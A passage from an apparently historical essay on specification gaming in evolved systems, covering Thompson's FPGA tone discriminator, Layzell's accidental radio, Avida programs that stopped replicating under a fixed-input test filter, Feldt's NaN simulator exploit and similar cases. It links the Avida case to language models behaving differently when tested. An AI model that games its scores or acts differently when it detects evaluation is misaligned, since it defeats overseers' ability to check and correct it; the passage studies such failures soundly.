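No two chips have exactly the same delays and capacitances, so Thompson suspected that the circuit relied on the peculiarities of the cells where it had evolved. He loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The best circuit's performance fell by about 7%, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect fitness there. After 100 more generations in the new region, the population again contained a perfect circuit. The original circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same type.

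To test the effect of temperature, Thompson heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. At the normal 31 degrees Celsius, the output was steadily low for any frequency below 1.6 kHz and steadily high for any above 4.5 kHz, so the circuit easily separated the 1 kHz and 10 kHz test tones. Heating the chip to 43 degrees raised these limits so far that the output for the 10 kHz tone sometimes dropped to zero. Cooling it to 23.5 degrees lowered them, and the output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts. The circuit had no clock, so its timing could depend only on physical properties that change with temperature.

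The temperature had varied by about ten degrees during the run, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. Thompson thought nobody could reasonably expect more of it. Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit had evolved to work only at the laboratory's temperature, which is true in a sense but suggests a more fragile circuit than the one Thompson measured.

### Robustness as a research problem

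Thompson nevertheless called this tailoring to exact conditions the "outstanding problem" with giving evolution a free hand. He planned to test each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and to score it on how well it worked across all of them. The chips could run at the same time, so this would not slow the search. He hoped to make a general solution easier to evolve than a specialised one.

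Thompson returned to the problem in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998). This work led to an apparatus he named the Evolvatron, which *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) describes as an artificial environment that exposed evolving circuits to a range of controlled conditions. Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell used the same two tones again in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000). This time they also required the circuit to be robust, according to lecture slides by Silva and Floriano.

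Thompson stated a general weakness of his method, designed equipment to study it and kept working on it for several years. The weakness was that evolved circuits could depend on the conditions in which they were tested, but he did not ask whether scores in general can be satisfied in unwanted ways.

Xilinx later discontinued the chip, and most manufacturers kept the configuration formats of their newer chips secret, which held up this line of research for nearly two decades. Whitley and colleagues revived it on a modern Lattice chip after others had worked out its configuration format. They first designed a simple unclocked oscillator by hand and loaded it onto four chips of the same model, where its frequency ranged from 9.4 to 9.9 MHz. They then took an oscillator evolved on one chip and tried it on three others. Two gave no output, and the third ran at a completely different frequency.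 The contrast suggests that small manufacturing differences, which only shift the frequency of a conventional design, can stop an evolved one from working. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* describes a repeat of Thompson's experiment on Lattice hardware, which again produced a tone discriminator.

### The oscillator that became a radio

FPGAs had other drawbacks for understanding evolved circuits. Layzell (1998), in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, complained that researchers could not choose the components and that test equipment could reach only a small part of the chip. His alternative was a circuit board with sockets for ordinary components and about 1,500 electronic switches. A computer could set the switches in under a millisecond to connect the components in any combination.

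Layzell used this board to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. Oscillators normally get their timing from a capacitor, but he supplied only ten transistors. Bird and Layzell reported in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002) that ten transistors wired at random almost never oscillate, so evolution had nothing to select in early runs that rewarded only oscillation. To get evolution started, Layzell also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was just noise.

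The equipment took 20 measurements over two milliseconds. If *a* is the average strength of the output, *f* its average frequency and *T* the target of 25,000 Hz, the score was

fitness = *a* + *k* × (*f*ₘᵢₙ / *f*ₘₐₓ) × (*T* − |*T* − *f*|)

for frequencies above 60 Hz, and simply *a* for anything lower. Here *k* is a constant, and *f*ₘᵢₙ and *f*ₘₐₓ are the lowest and highest of the 20 frequencies. The fraction rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket rewards one close to the target.

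This formula does not require the circuit to generate the signal. Suppose a circuit amplifies a signal from elsewhere, and the measured frequency averages 24 kHz but varies between 23 and 25 kHz. Leaving out *k*, the second term is (23/25) × 24,000 = 22,080, or 88% of its maximum. The signal has to stay this steady for only two milliseconds, about 50 cycles.

Layzell chose the 60 Hz limit so that the equipment would not mistake the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply for oscillation, but he had not allowed for signals from the computers.

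Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators that came within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but on the oscilloscope their output was weak, at 10 to 50 millivolts, and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from PCs in the laboratory. The circuit board's metal tracks served as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high input resistance that this kind of receiver needs.

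Bird and Layzell supported this with a simple test. When somebody put a hand near one of these circuits, its output voltage rose and stayed up, and it fell again if the person was earthed. This is good evidence that the circuits were extremely sensitive to their electrical surroundings. The evidence that the signals came from the PCs is weaker, because they report no trial with the computers switched off and introduce the radio explanation with "it seems". That explanation fits the weak, unsteady output, and they offer no other.

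### The soldering iron and the oscilloscope

Some of the genuine oscillators also had peculiar requirements. Replacing the transistors with others of the same type changed the frequency by as much as 30%. One group of circuits stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron nearby, even though the laboratory had good power supplies and filters. When the computer set up these circuits again, they worked with the iron plugged in or unplugged, but only if the switches closed in their original order. Bird and Layzell guessed that the circuits needed some starting condition, such as a stored charge, that a tiny disturbance in the power supply could destroy.

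In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to observe them. Current was flowing to earth through the instrument. He checked this by simulating the circuit with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope, and the simulated circuit worked.

Bird and Layzell concluded from these cases that unconstrained evolution in hardware may exploit any physical property of its surroundings that can affect how a circuit behaves. Sims had written much the same about bugs in simulated physics as a warning to programmers, but Bird and Layzell considered this sensitivity to the surroundings the most valuable thing about their method.

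### How a device can acquire a new sense

Bird and Layzell wanted to know how organisms come to sense things that their ancestors could not. New senses often evolve from existing parts. One bone in the mammalian ear derives from a bone that supported the gills and later the jaw in fish. Researchers had used evolutionary algorithms to improve sensors, but in a simulation the programmer must specify in advance what there is to sense and how each sensor responds to it. A simulated circuit could have picked up the PCs' radio waves only if somebody had thought to include them.

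They knew of only one earlier device that had built a new sensor for itself. In 1958 the British cybernetician Gordon Pask passed current through electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution, where threads of iron grew along the paths that carried the most current. Pask rewarded useful behaviour by supplying more current, which allowed more threads to grow. In about half a day he trained one dish to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one, without specifying what the sensor should be made of or where it should form.

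According to Bird and Layzell, a device can do this only if it exists in the physical world, its parts have no fixed function, and those parts respond to many kinds of stimulus. Their argument about simulation is convincing when it concerns stimuli that the programmer left out altogether. Sims's swimmers show that a simulated creature can find an influence nobody intended to include, but that influence was an error in the program and revealed nothing about the physical world.

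In *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, Bird, Layzell and colleagues recommended such devices to artists who wanted interactive works that could surprise their makers. They acknowledged that constraining evolution would make the circuits more robust, but would also lose the possible advantages of unconventional designs, including new sensors.

In Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), the journalist put the story more bluntly, saying that the circuit had cheated. Layzell told him that he had felt "a mixture of respect and humor", as when a child solves a familiar problem in an original way, and Bird valued the radio as a vivid aid to thinking. Jason Lohn, who evolved antennas at NASA, came closer to a warning in the same article, saying of evolution, "It'll exploit anything you put within its reach." He had seen researchers repair a faulty wire and lose many of their most promising circuits,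 which had evolved with the fault.

### Exploits and unexpected valid solutions

Lehman and colleagues place Thompson's circuit under "Unexpected, Yet Valid, Solutions", their heading for legitimate solutions that exceeded the experimenter's expectations, rather than ones that subverted the experimenter's intent or used a hidden bug. Under the same heading they put a program that Babak Hodjat evolved to select and forward an input signal. It seemed to contain too few rules to do the job, so his team assumed there was a bug in the scoring and tested the program on every possible case, but it passed them all. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the computer evaluated them.

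Nobody could check Thompson's circuit so thoroughly, because the possible conditions included every chip and every temperature. The argument for calling it an exploit is that an engineer who asks for a circuit design usually wants one that works on any chip with the same part number, but Thompson's score measured performance on only one corner of one chip. The winner performed worse elsewhere. Thompson planned a remedy similar to Sims's for the towers, which was to change the test to cover something he had wanted but not measured.

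Thompson's circuit performed its task, unlike an evolved tower that falls over instead of walking. It told the tones apart, handled frequencies not used during evolution, and stayed reliable over the range of temperatures in which it had evolved. Thompson described the task as a first step, not an application, and had argued beforehand for letting evolution use the physics of the chip. He got what he intended, so the circuit does not qualify as specification gaming. If the goal had been to manufacture thousands of working chips, the same result could reasonably be called specification gaming.

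Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) proposed in *Explorations in design space* that conventional methods never consider most possible circuits, and that evolution might find better ones among the rest. This is another reason for caution about the word "exploit", because anyone who dismisses a circuit for breaking the usual design rules would also dismiss any such discoveries.

The radio is a much clearer case of specification gaming. Layzell was trying to evolve an oscillator, but got circuits that did not oscillate, even on the board and in the room where he tested them. The fault lay in the fitness measure, which rewarded amplified noise regardless of where the signal came from. A real oscillator would have scored higher because its output would have been stronger and steadier, so the radios resemble the coasting swimmers more than the towers. Bird and Layzell made good use of the run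 and found the radios more interesting than the oscillators they had wanted, but it still failed at its original task.

Whitley and colleagues produced a milder example when they evolved their oscillator. They counted how often its output rose past a set voltage in one second and rewarded counts near the target. The winning circuit reached the target with irregularly spaced dips, and its count was off by as much as 100 Hz in repeated measurements. They suggested that a one-second test might be too short to enforce a steady rhythm.

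Whether a solution that uses unexpected physics counts as specification gaming depends on what the researchers wanted. In another of Lehman and colleagues' anecdotes, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper to see how far it could move a box without grasping it. The algorithm found movements that struck the box in a way that forced the gripper open and wedged the box inside. The physics was genuine and the box moved, but the researchers had meant to study an arm that could not grip. If they had been looking for ways to keep a damaged robot working, the same movements would have been a success.

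Layzell's oscilloscope circuits are harder to classify. Like Thompson's circuit, they performed the requested task on the board where they evolved. A user can keep Thompson's chip within ten degrees of a set temperature, but is unlikely to leave an oscilloscope permanently attached to one of Layzell's circuits.

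## Avida organisms that stopped replicating when tested

Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, tried to stop a population of evolving programs from replicating any faster. His system tested every mutant and deleted those that copied themselves faster than their parents, but the population sped up anyway. The programs that took over stopped replicating when tested but replicated outside the test, much as some language models now behave differently when tested. These programs got around a rule Ofria had added to control the experiment, whereas Sims and Layzell had trouble with their scoring formulas.

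### Programs that earn processor time

Ofria was using Avida, a software platform for experiments on self-replicating programs. The physicist Chris Adami started it at Caltech in the early 1990s, and Ofria helped design it there as a graduate student. Ofria and Wilke (2004) explain its principles and tools in *Avida*.

An Avida organism is a list of instructions that runs on its own virtual processor. Experiments typically start with a hand-written program that can only copy itself. The program copies its instructions one at a time into a new program and then divides. Copying errors supply the mutations. The new program goes to a random place in the world and replaces whatever was there, so organisms compete for space.

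The organisms also compete for processor time. Avida gives them numbers as inputs and speeds up any organism that outputs the correct result of a logic function. One such function, AND, compares two binary numbers digit by digit and returns a 1 wherever both have a 1. According to *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, a recent Avida study, performing AND takes at least nine instructions in the right order. The speedup can easily outweigh the time spent on extra instructions. Suppose an organism executes 200 instructions to make one copy, and a new task adds 10 instructions but doubles its processor time. In the time it used to take to make one copy, it can now execute 400 instructions and make 400 ÷ 210, or about 1.9, copies.

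In *Digital Evolution* (2003), O'Neill quotes Adami as calling these rewards the most important difference from Tierra, Thomas Ray's earlier system, which had inspired Adami. Organisms could also exploit the rewards. The inputs were originally 16 bits long, and Ofria and Wilke recall in a later book chapter that random guessing often took less time than computing the answer.

Guessing could benefit a program. If the input digits are random, AND returns a 0 at any one position three times out of four. A program that always outputs zero is therefore right at all 16 positions with probability (3/4)¹⁶, or about 1 in 100, and each attempt takes very little computation. With 32 digits, the probability falls to about 1 in 10,000. Ofria and Wilke report that the team lengthened the inputs to 32 bits.

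### Separating speed from robustness

Ofria's test arose from research on high mutation rates. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), by Claus Wilke, Ofria and three colleagues, showed that a slower replicator can beat a faster one if mutations are frequent enough. The researchers founded two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant organism from the low-mutation population replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When these two organisms competed at a range of mutation rates, the slower one won in all 12 cases once the rate was high enough.

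An organism that copies itself more slowly can still win if more of its copies work. Suppose organism A makes 15 copies in the time that B makes 10, but at a high mutation rate only 40% of A's copies work, compared with 80% of B's. A then has 6 working copies and B has 8. A Caltech news release describes the faster type as sitting on a "high and narrow peak", where a small genetic change causes a large drop in fitness. The slower type sits on a lower, flatter peak, and the researchers called the effect "survival of the flattest".

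An Avida population can adapt to such conditions by becoming more robust to mutations and, at the same time, by evolving to perform more tasks and replicate faster. Ofria wanted to study robustness separately, so he tried to block every mutation that increased the replication rate.

### A test with fixed inputs

Ofria set Avida to pause whenever a mutation occurred and run the mutant alone in a separate test environment. The system deleted mutants that replicated faster than their parents and left the rest in the population. Lehman and colleagues, who include Ofria, report that replication rates held steady at first and then unexpectedly started to rise.

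After a period of confusion, Ofria found that every test used the same input numbers, while organisms in the population received random ones. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test's numbers, so the test detected no improvement.

A program can behave differently when tested without having any concept of a test. Avida has conditional instructions, which make other steps depend on a comparison. Suppose a mutation makes part of a genome run only when the first input exceeds some value, and the fixed number used in the test is smaller. The mutation doesn't affect speed, so the mutant passes. But any task that later evolves in that part of the genome will run in the population and never in the test. Replication rates may have stayed constant for a while because no such condition had appeared yet. Meanwhile, the filter deleted every mutant that replicated faster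 in the test, so the first faster mutant to pass had no fast competitors.

Ofria's filter was especially vulnerable because it was meant to remove mutants that natural selection favored. Any mutant that wrongly passed was a fast replicator and would spread. A filter against *harmful* mutations should have much less trouble, since a slow mutant that gets through will usually die out. Avida researchers built such filters. Richard Lenski, a Michigan State biologist who worked with Ofria, told O'Neill in 2003 about an experiment that tested each new mutation and either allowed or disallowed it. *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013) compared populations in which the researchers blocked harmful mutations with unrestricted populations. The unrestricted populations reached higher fitness because some harmful mutations made later improvements possible.

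Accounts differ on what Ofria's organisms did in the test. An article in Discover (2005) reports that they "stopped processing numbers", whereas Lehman and colleagues write that they appeared not to replicate at all. Either behaviour would pass, because the test rejected only mutants that were faster than their parents. Skipping the rewarded task seems the simpler change, since that alone returns an organism to its unrewarded speed, and it fits better with what evolved next. But Ofria already used the phrase "play dead" in 2005, and neither account includes the code of an evolved organism, so it is unclear which version is right.

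### Doing the task half the time

Ofria's first fix was to give the test environment random inputs with the same distribution as in the population, so that no particular number identified the test environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because organisms evolved that performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. They could have used the random inputs as their source of chance. For instance, a program that does a task only when its first input is larger than its second will do it about half the time.

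Such an organism has a 50% chance of skipping the task during the test and surviving. An illustration with invented numbers shows why a 50% risk of deletion can be worth taking. It assumes that:

- time passes in rounds, and an organism makes one copy per round without the task and two copies with it;
- the mutant performs the task in half of all rounds, at random;
- the test lasts one round and happens only once, when the mutant first appears;
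- no further mutations occur, and the population has room to grow.

An ordinary lineage doubles every round. A mutant that has passed the test makes 1.5 copies per round on average, so its lineage grows by a factor of 2.5 each round. The test has an even chance of deleting the mutant at the start, so its expected number of descendants after *n* rounds is ½ × 2.5ⁿ, compared with 2ⁿ for an ordinary organism.

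| Rounds after the test | Ordinary lineage | Mutant lineage, if it passed | Mutant lineage, allowing for the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 8 | 15.6 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 39.1 | 19.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9,537 | 4,768 |

The faster growth makes up for the risk shortly after the third round. After ten rounds the mutant's expected number of descendants is almost five times that of the ordinary organism.

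The last assumption is unrealistic at high mutation rates, where many of the mutant's own copies would carry new mutations and face tests of their own. If a share *m* of the copies has to pass again, each with a 50% chance, the lineage grows per round by a factor of

1 + 1.5 × (1 − *m*/2),

which is greater than 2 only if *m* is below two-thirds. Ofria and Wilke count one mutation per genome per generation as a high rate. If mutations strike independently, about 63% of copies then have at least one, so the gamble would barely pay. An organism that performed the task less often would run a smaller risk and could still gain at higher mutation rates.

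Ofria eventually fixed the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and eliminating, as the population ran, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. The separate test had been a proxy for an organism's replication speed in the population. Once he measured that speed directly, organisms could no longer benefit from behaving differently in the test.

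### What Ofria made of it, and when he told it

The *Discover* article describes Ofria as sounding both admiring and rueful. He had been promoting Avida as a system that gave researchers full knowledge and control, he said, "except I can't get them to stop adapting". The article compares his organisms to bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics. On that view, the test was a new danger, and the organisms adapted to it as any population would. The account by Lehman and colleagues ends with the successful repair, which removed an obstacle to the study of robustness. They do not say what the study then found.

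Ofria had nevertheless drawn a wider lesson in the book chapter, where he and Wilke describe Avida as in many ways its own bug tester and warn, "If we make a mistake, the organisms will exploit it." They add that not all "cheating" will be as easy to find as the guessing was, and advise researchers always to step through a population and work out how some of its organisms function. Their warning applies to every experiment on the platform and, unlike Sims's warning about simulated physics, covers badly chosen tasks as well as bugs, but it is still practical advice for Avida's users.

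Avida's analysis tools trace a genome's execution line by line in a test environment, but an organism like those in Ofria's experiment could look harmless there unless the researcher varied the inputs. Sometimes it took an outsider to notice an anomaly, as when reviewers of one Avida article saw that its data fell into two clusters. Some organisms had doubled their genomes through a quirk of the copying loop. Their genomes had an odd number of instructions and had acquired a second copy instruction, so the loop checked for the end of the genome only after every second instruction, missed it and copied everything again.

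Most of what is known about the failed filter comes from recollection. The abstract of the 2001 paper describes populations at two mutation rates and contests between them, but doesn't mention a filter on beneficial mutations. Lehman and colleagues cite that paper for the general line of research, so the citation doesn't establish whether Ofria ran his experiment before or after it. In May 2005, *Discover* reported that he had run it "not long ago", but described only the fixed inputs. The collection by Lehman and colleagues, first released in 2018, also describes the organisms that performed tasks at random and the repair that finally stopped them. Ofria complained in the 2005 article that he couldn't stop the adaptation. He may not have found the repair yet, or the article may have left it out.

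### Food and poison in strict alternation

An unintended regularity also spoiled an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune on catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it knew before when it learns something new. Their networks could change their own connections during their lifetimes. Each network met the same objects several times and was rewarded for eating food and punished for eating poison. The researchers changed which objects were poisonous every generation so that evolution could not build the answers into the genome.

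They had therefore foreseen and blocked one shortcut but overlooked the strict alternation of food and poison. The best networks had almost no connections or internal neurons and just reversed their most recent reward, eating one item and refusing the next.

Alternating needed a much simpler network than learning did, and it could also earn a better score. Suppose there are four objects, two of them poisonous. A network that learns has to try each object to find out which are safe, so it eats poison twice, while a network that alternates makes at most one mistake, if it starts on the wrong item.

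Lehman and colleagues, who include all three researchers, say that the networks circumvented the research question instead of shedding light on it. Randomising the order stopped them, whereas random inputs had not stopped Ofria's organisms. A network that ate at random would do no better than chance and would have to keep guessing, while an Avida organism that got through the test by luck kept its advantage afterwards and passed it on.

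### Parasites in Tierra

Thomas Ray's Tierra, developed in 1990, had no fitness function or rewards for tasks. Its organisms were self-copying machine code, and the system removed the oldest programs and those that produced the most errors. Ray hoped for an alien tree of life. He expected to tinker, perhaps for years, before anything interesting happened, but complex ecologies appeared the first time the system ran without crashing.

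Parasites in Tierra exploited the way programs jumped between instructions. A program searched for a short pattern, called a template, that matched one of its own, and the search could find a match in a neighbouring program. Some organisms lost the code for copying and ran a neighbour's copying code instead. These parasites spread because their shorter genomes took less computation to copy. Hosts whose templates no longer matched escaped them, but parasites with new templates could exploit these hosts again. Two other types appeared later: hyperparasites, which used parasites' processors to copy their own genomes, and "cheaters", which stole processor time from cooperating neighbours.

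The parasites exploited other organisms and a feature of the system by using templates in a way Ray had not expected, but they did not defeat any purpose of his. Lehman and colleagues classify the parasites under convergence with biology and Ofria's organisms under misspecified fitness functions. That distinction seems right, because Ofria's filter existed to keep replication rates constant and the organisms that evaded it defeated that purpose. If Ray had been trying to breed the shortest program that could copy itself unaided, and had measured only length and number of descendants, the same parasites would have been a clear case of specification gaming.

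## A simulated aircraft brake, and evolution as a way to find bugs

Sims called evolution an amusing way to debug a simulator, and Ofria and Wilke described Avida as its own bug tester, but none of them built anything on the idea. In 1997 Robert Feldt, a software engineering researcher at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, was evolving programs to brake landing aircraft when the programs achieved near-perfect scores through a fault in his simulator. Five years later he presented a tool that used evolution to look for such faults on purpose.

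### Evolving eighty versions of one program

Feldt wanted to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write programs to the same specification and the programs vote on the output, so that a correct majority can overrule a faulty program. This is expensive, and teams with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (1998), Feldt proposed evolving the versions instead, changing the evolutionary algorithm's settings between runs so that the programs would differ.

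His test problem was a system that stops aircraft on a runway. (Lehman and colleagues put it on an aircraft carrier, but Feldt took his requirements from a US Air Force specification for portable arresting gear.) An aircraft hooks a cable, the cable pulls tape off two drums, and a computer sets the brake pressure on the drums. For every 10 metres of cable, the evolved program received measurements such as the drum's rotation speed and returned a pressure for the next 10 metres. It had to meet four requirements:

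- stop the aircraft within 335 metres, as close as possible to a target distance;
- keep the force in the cable below 360 kilonewtons;
- slow the pilot by no more than 2.8 g, or 2.8 times the acceleration due to gravity;
- keep the force on the hook within the aircraft's structural limit.

The program did not know how heavy the aircraft was. The heaviest weighed 25,000 kilograms and could carry 88.1 million joules of kinetic energy. Stopping it in 335 metres takes an average force of

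88,100,000 ÷ 335 ≈ 263,000 newtons.

The same force would decelerate the lightest aircraft, at 4,000 kilograms, at about 6.7 g, more than twice the pilot's limit. A good program therefore had to estimate the weight from how the drums turned.

Programs received penalty points for breaking the requirements in simulated landings, and a perfect program scored zero. An overrun incurred 80% of the maximum penalty plus up to the remaining 20%, depending on the aircraft's speed at the 335-metre mark, so programs that nearly stopped the aircraft were penalised less than programs that barely braked. Each run evolved 1,000 programs for 200 generations and tested each program on 25 landings, for a total of five million landings.

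### How a huge force can count as zero

Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but Lehman and colleagues, who include him, report that nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. In their account, the programs created a force too large for the computer to store, and the number rolled over to zero. The simulator then registered no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot.

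Whole numbers can behave like this. A 32-bit integer can hold 4,294,967,296 different values before the count starts again, so a force of exactly 4,294,967,296 newtons would be stored as zero. But Feldt's programs used floating-point numbers, which a computer stores as a string of digits and an exponent. In Java, the language of his simulator, a floating-point result that is too large becomes a special value called infinity. Infinity is greater than 360 kilonewtons, so an ordinary check on the cable would catch it.

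Feldt's doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002), gives a different explanation. At a crucial step the evolved programs returned "not a number", or NaN, and the simulator mishandled it. A computer stores NaN when a calculation has no defined result, such as infinity minus infinity. Checking whether NaN is greater than a number always returns false.

This explanation is more convincing because it fits the way floating-point numbers work and Feldt wrote it only about five years after the event. The two accounts may have a common origin, since an overflow can produce a NaN. Suppose a simulator records the highest force in the cable, starting at zero and replacing the stored figure whenever a new force is greater. The largest number Java can store is about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, so 10²⁰⁰ × 10²⁰⁰ becomes infinity.

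| What the program calculates | Resulting force | Greater than zero? | Highest force stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary pressure | 250 kilonewtons | Yes | 250 kilonewtons |
| 10²⁰⁰ × 10²⁰⁰ | Infinity | Yes | Infinity |
| (10²⁰⁰ × 10²⁰⁰) − (10²⁰⁰ × 10²⁰⁰) | NaN | No | 0 |

A similar rule could make the aircraft "stop". If the simulation runs while the speed is greater than zero, it ends as soon as the speed becomes NaN. Both rules are guesses, because Feldt did not publish the faulty code, but they match his description of a simulated aircraft that met its goal "without expending any energy".

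The exploit soon spread to the whole population. Feldt easily found the fault by tracing a single simulated landing. He corrected it, reviewed the rest of the simulator for similar faults and restarted the experiment. Other researchers in his department had already used the simulator, presumably with controllers that returned ordinary numbers.

The published results show how implausible the early scores were. Feldt tested the best program from each of 80 runs on 10,000 landings. Even the most successful program failed on 392, and the least successful failed on 3,609.

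His 1998 article does not mention the exploit. It says only that the evaluation environment must be free from errors because it is a "single point of failure" on which every version depends. An error there was a particular danger for N-version programming, where voting helps only if the versions fail in different ways. If eighty programs had all evolved to exploit the same fault, voting among them would not prevent the brake from failing.

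### When the score leaves out what experts know

Feldt's simulator contained an ordinary programming error. *Evolutionary Algorithms as Fitness Function Debuggers* (Mansanne, Carrère, Ehinger and Schoenauer, 1999) describes a case in which the measure of success was wrong.

They wanted to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. Echoes give only travel times, and converting these into depths requires knowing the speed of sound in the rock. One way to check a guess about the rock is to see whether microphones in different places give the same result.

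If a rock boundary lies 1,000 metres down, under rock that carries sound at 2,000 metres per second, a microphone beside the explosion picks up the echo after 1 second. A microphone 1,500 metres away picks it up after 1.25 seconds, because the sound travels 2,500 metres along a slanted path. Wrongly assuming a speed of 2,400 metres per second gives a depth of 1,200 metres from the first microphone and about 1,300 from the second, while the correct speed gives 1,000 metres from both.

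Agreement between the microphones is a good test if sound travels at the same speed throughout the rock, but a much weaker one if each patch of rock can have its own speed. Suppose a candidate layout has a speed of 2,400 metres per second directly below the explosion and an average of 2,264 along the slanted path. If we ignore the way real sound waves bend, both microphones indicate a depth of 1,200 metres, which is wrong by 200 metres.

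Lehman and colleagues report that the four researchers used a standard geological criterion based on how the waves align, and were delighted when evolution produced layouts with very high scores. Then an expert looked at the layouts, which were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, and said that nobody with "even the smallest experience in seismic data" could consider them a solution.

The title of the 1999 paper extends Sims's idea of debugging to the fitness function, which in this case was a criterion that specialists already used rather than a hasty invention. It had presumably worked well for geologists because they only applied it to layouts that looked like real geology. An evolutionary algorithm that starts from random layouts is not limited to realistic ones.

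The physicists who worked with William Punch had the same trouble with their well-vetted model of carbon, in which the winning atoms all sat on one point. Such a pile may have scored so well because it contains so many pairs of atoms. A buckyball has 60 atoms with three neighbours each, which makes 90 bonds, while 60 atoms on one point form 1,770 pairs. If the model assigned each pair at zero distance only a tenth of the energy of a normal bond, the pile would be worth 177 bonds, almost twice as many as the buckyball. Real atoms never get that close, so the physicists had little reason to check how their model behaved at that distance.

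Punch's runs exposed two gaps in an established model. That is a good result for anyone who wants to debug the model, but the physicists wanted new molecules.

Christian Gagné and three colleagues obtained an equally impractical result in 2008 when they evolved a system of lenses. An earlier study, using a different kind of optimisation, had identified two families of designs as probably the best possible. The evolved design beat them by a factor of two and met every formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Lehman and colleagues say such cases occur because experts don't think to rule out solutions that strike them as ridiculous. Seeing such a solution can make them state a requirement they had only assumed.

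The remedy in these three cases was to add missing knowledge, but the amount differed greatly. A limit on thickness would exclude the giant lens, while excluding implausible geology requires describing plausible geology, which is a large part of what the expert knew.

### Winning by crashing the opponent

In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class in artificial intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament in which students' programs played tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, with five in a row needed to win. One student entered an evolved neural network that gave the coordinates of its moves through units with an exponential output, so it could choose squares very far away.

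Lehman and colleagues recount that the network won many games by immediately making an extremely distant move. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. An exponential unit can easily produce such a move, because an input of 10 gives e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A board 22,000 squares on a side has about 485 million squares. At one byte per square, it needs 485 megabytes, far more than an ordinary computer had in 1997.

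The network's distant moves were legal, but they defeated the purpose of a contest in playing skill. They also revealed a real defect, since a program for an unlimited board should be able to handle such moves. The other students had apparently never tried one. A search that isn't limited to sensible play can produce inputs that a human tester would not think of, and Feldt based his later tool on this ability.

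### From brake programs to a testing tool

Feldt first used his evolved programs to question the requirements. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (1999) analysed 400 brake programs and mapped how many failed for each combination of aircraft weight and speed. The method relied on ordinary failures, not exploits. Where many different programs fail, the problem or the specification may be at fault.

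Some failures formed separate clusters in the middle of the map. They came from the limit on hook force, which the Air Force document stated only for certain weights and speeds. In his 1998 article, Feldt explained these clusters and wrote that they could "almost be expected to appear". A year later he proposed asking the customer whether the limit should be a formula covering every weight and speed.

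The map raised other questions for the customer. None of the 400 programs exceeded the limit on cable force, so a weaker and cheaper cable might do. Some programs stopped heavy aircraft more reliably but braked light ones too hard for their pilots, while others did the opposite, so raising the 2.8 g limit slightly might make the problem much easier. Feldt acknowledged that he had been lucky to have a ready-made simulator and only two inputs to plot. He also warned that the map might show what is difficult for evolved programs, which had no memory, rather than for human programmers.

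In his 2002 thesis, Feldt wrote that evolutionary algorithms "ruthlessly exploit weaknesses in the scaffolding software", meaning the simulators and other code that supports evolution. He cited his own NaN fault and similar experiences that Peter Bentley, another evolutionary computation researcher, had described. He then designed a programmer's workbench to take advantage of this tendency.

The workbench evolves tests by combining small pieces of code that create data or call the software under development, running the resulting tests and rewarding those that do something new. A test that breaks a stated property of the software starts with a weight of 10, one that causes a new type of error gets 9, and one that only uses new input values gets 1. The programmer looks at the highest-scoring tests and says whether the software behaved correctly, and these judgements influence the search.

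Feldt demonstrated a prototype on a short function that should return the largest item in a list. He had deliberately made it skip the last item. His specification said that the result must be in the list and must be at least as large as every other item. The search found two problems:

- An empty list caused an error. The specification was also at fault, because an empty list has no item to return, and the programmer had to decide what should happen.
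- For a list containing −196,424,314 and 837,355,386, the function returned the negative number, which exposed the deliberate bug.

Later tests mixed numbers with text, and the programmer had to specify that the items must be comparable with one another.

This demonstration is modest, because random testing would have exposed the deliberate bug just as easily. The function fails whenever the largest item comes last, which happens in half of all random two-item lists and a tenth of ten-item lists. Feldt did not compare his search with a random one, partly because the programmer's involvement made it hard to define a fair comparison. The empty list is the more interesting result, because the program and the specification were both incomplete and the programmer learned something about what he wanted.

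### Search-based software engineering

In 2001 Mark Harman and Bryan Jones proposed search-based software engineering, which treats tasks such as choosing tests as searches for high-scoring candidates. Lehman and colleagues write that Feldt's brake experiment led to ideas about testing and requirements that others later identified as important early work in this field. (Researchers in the field later evolved program repairs too, and some of the repairs exploited the tests.)

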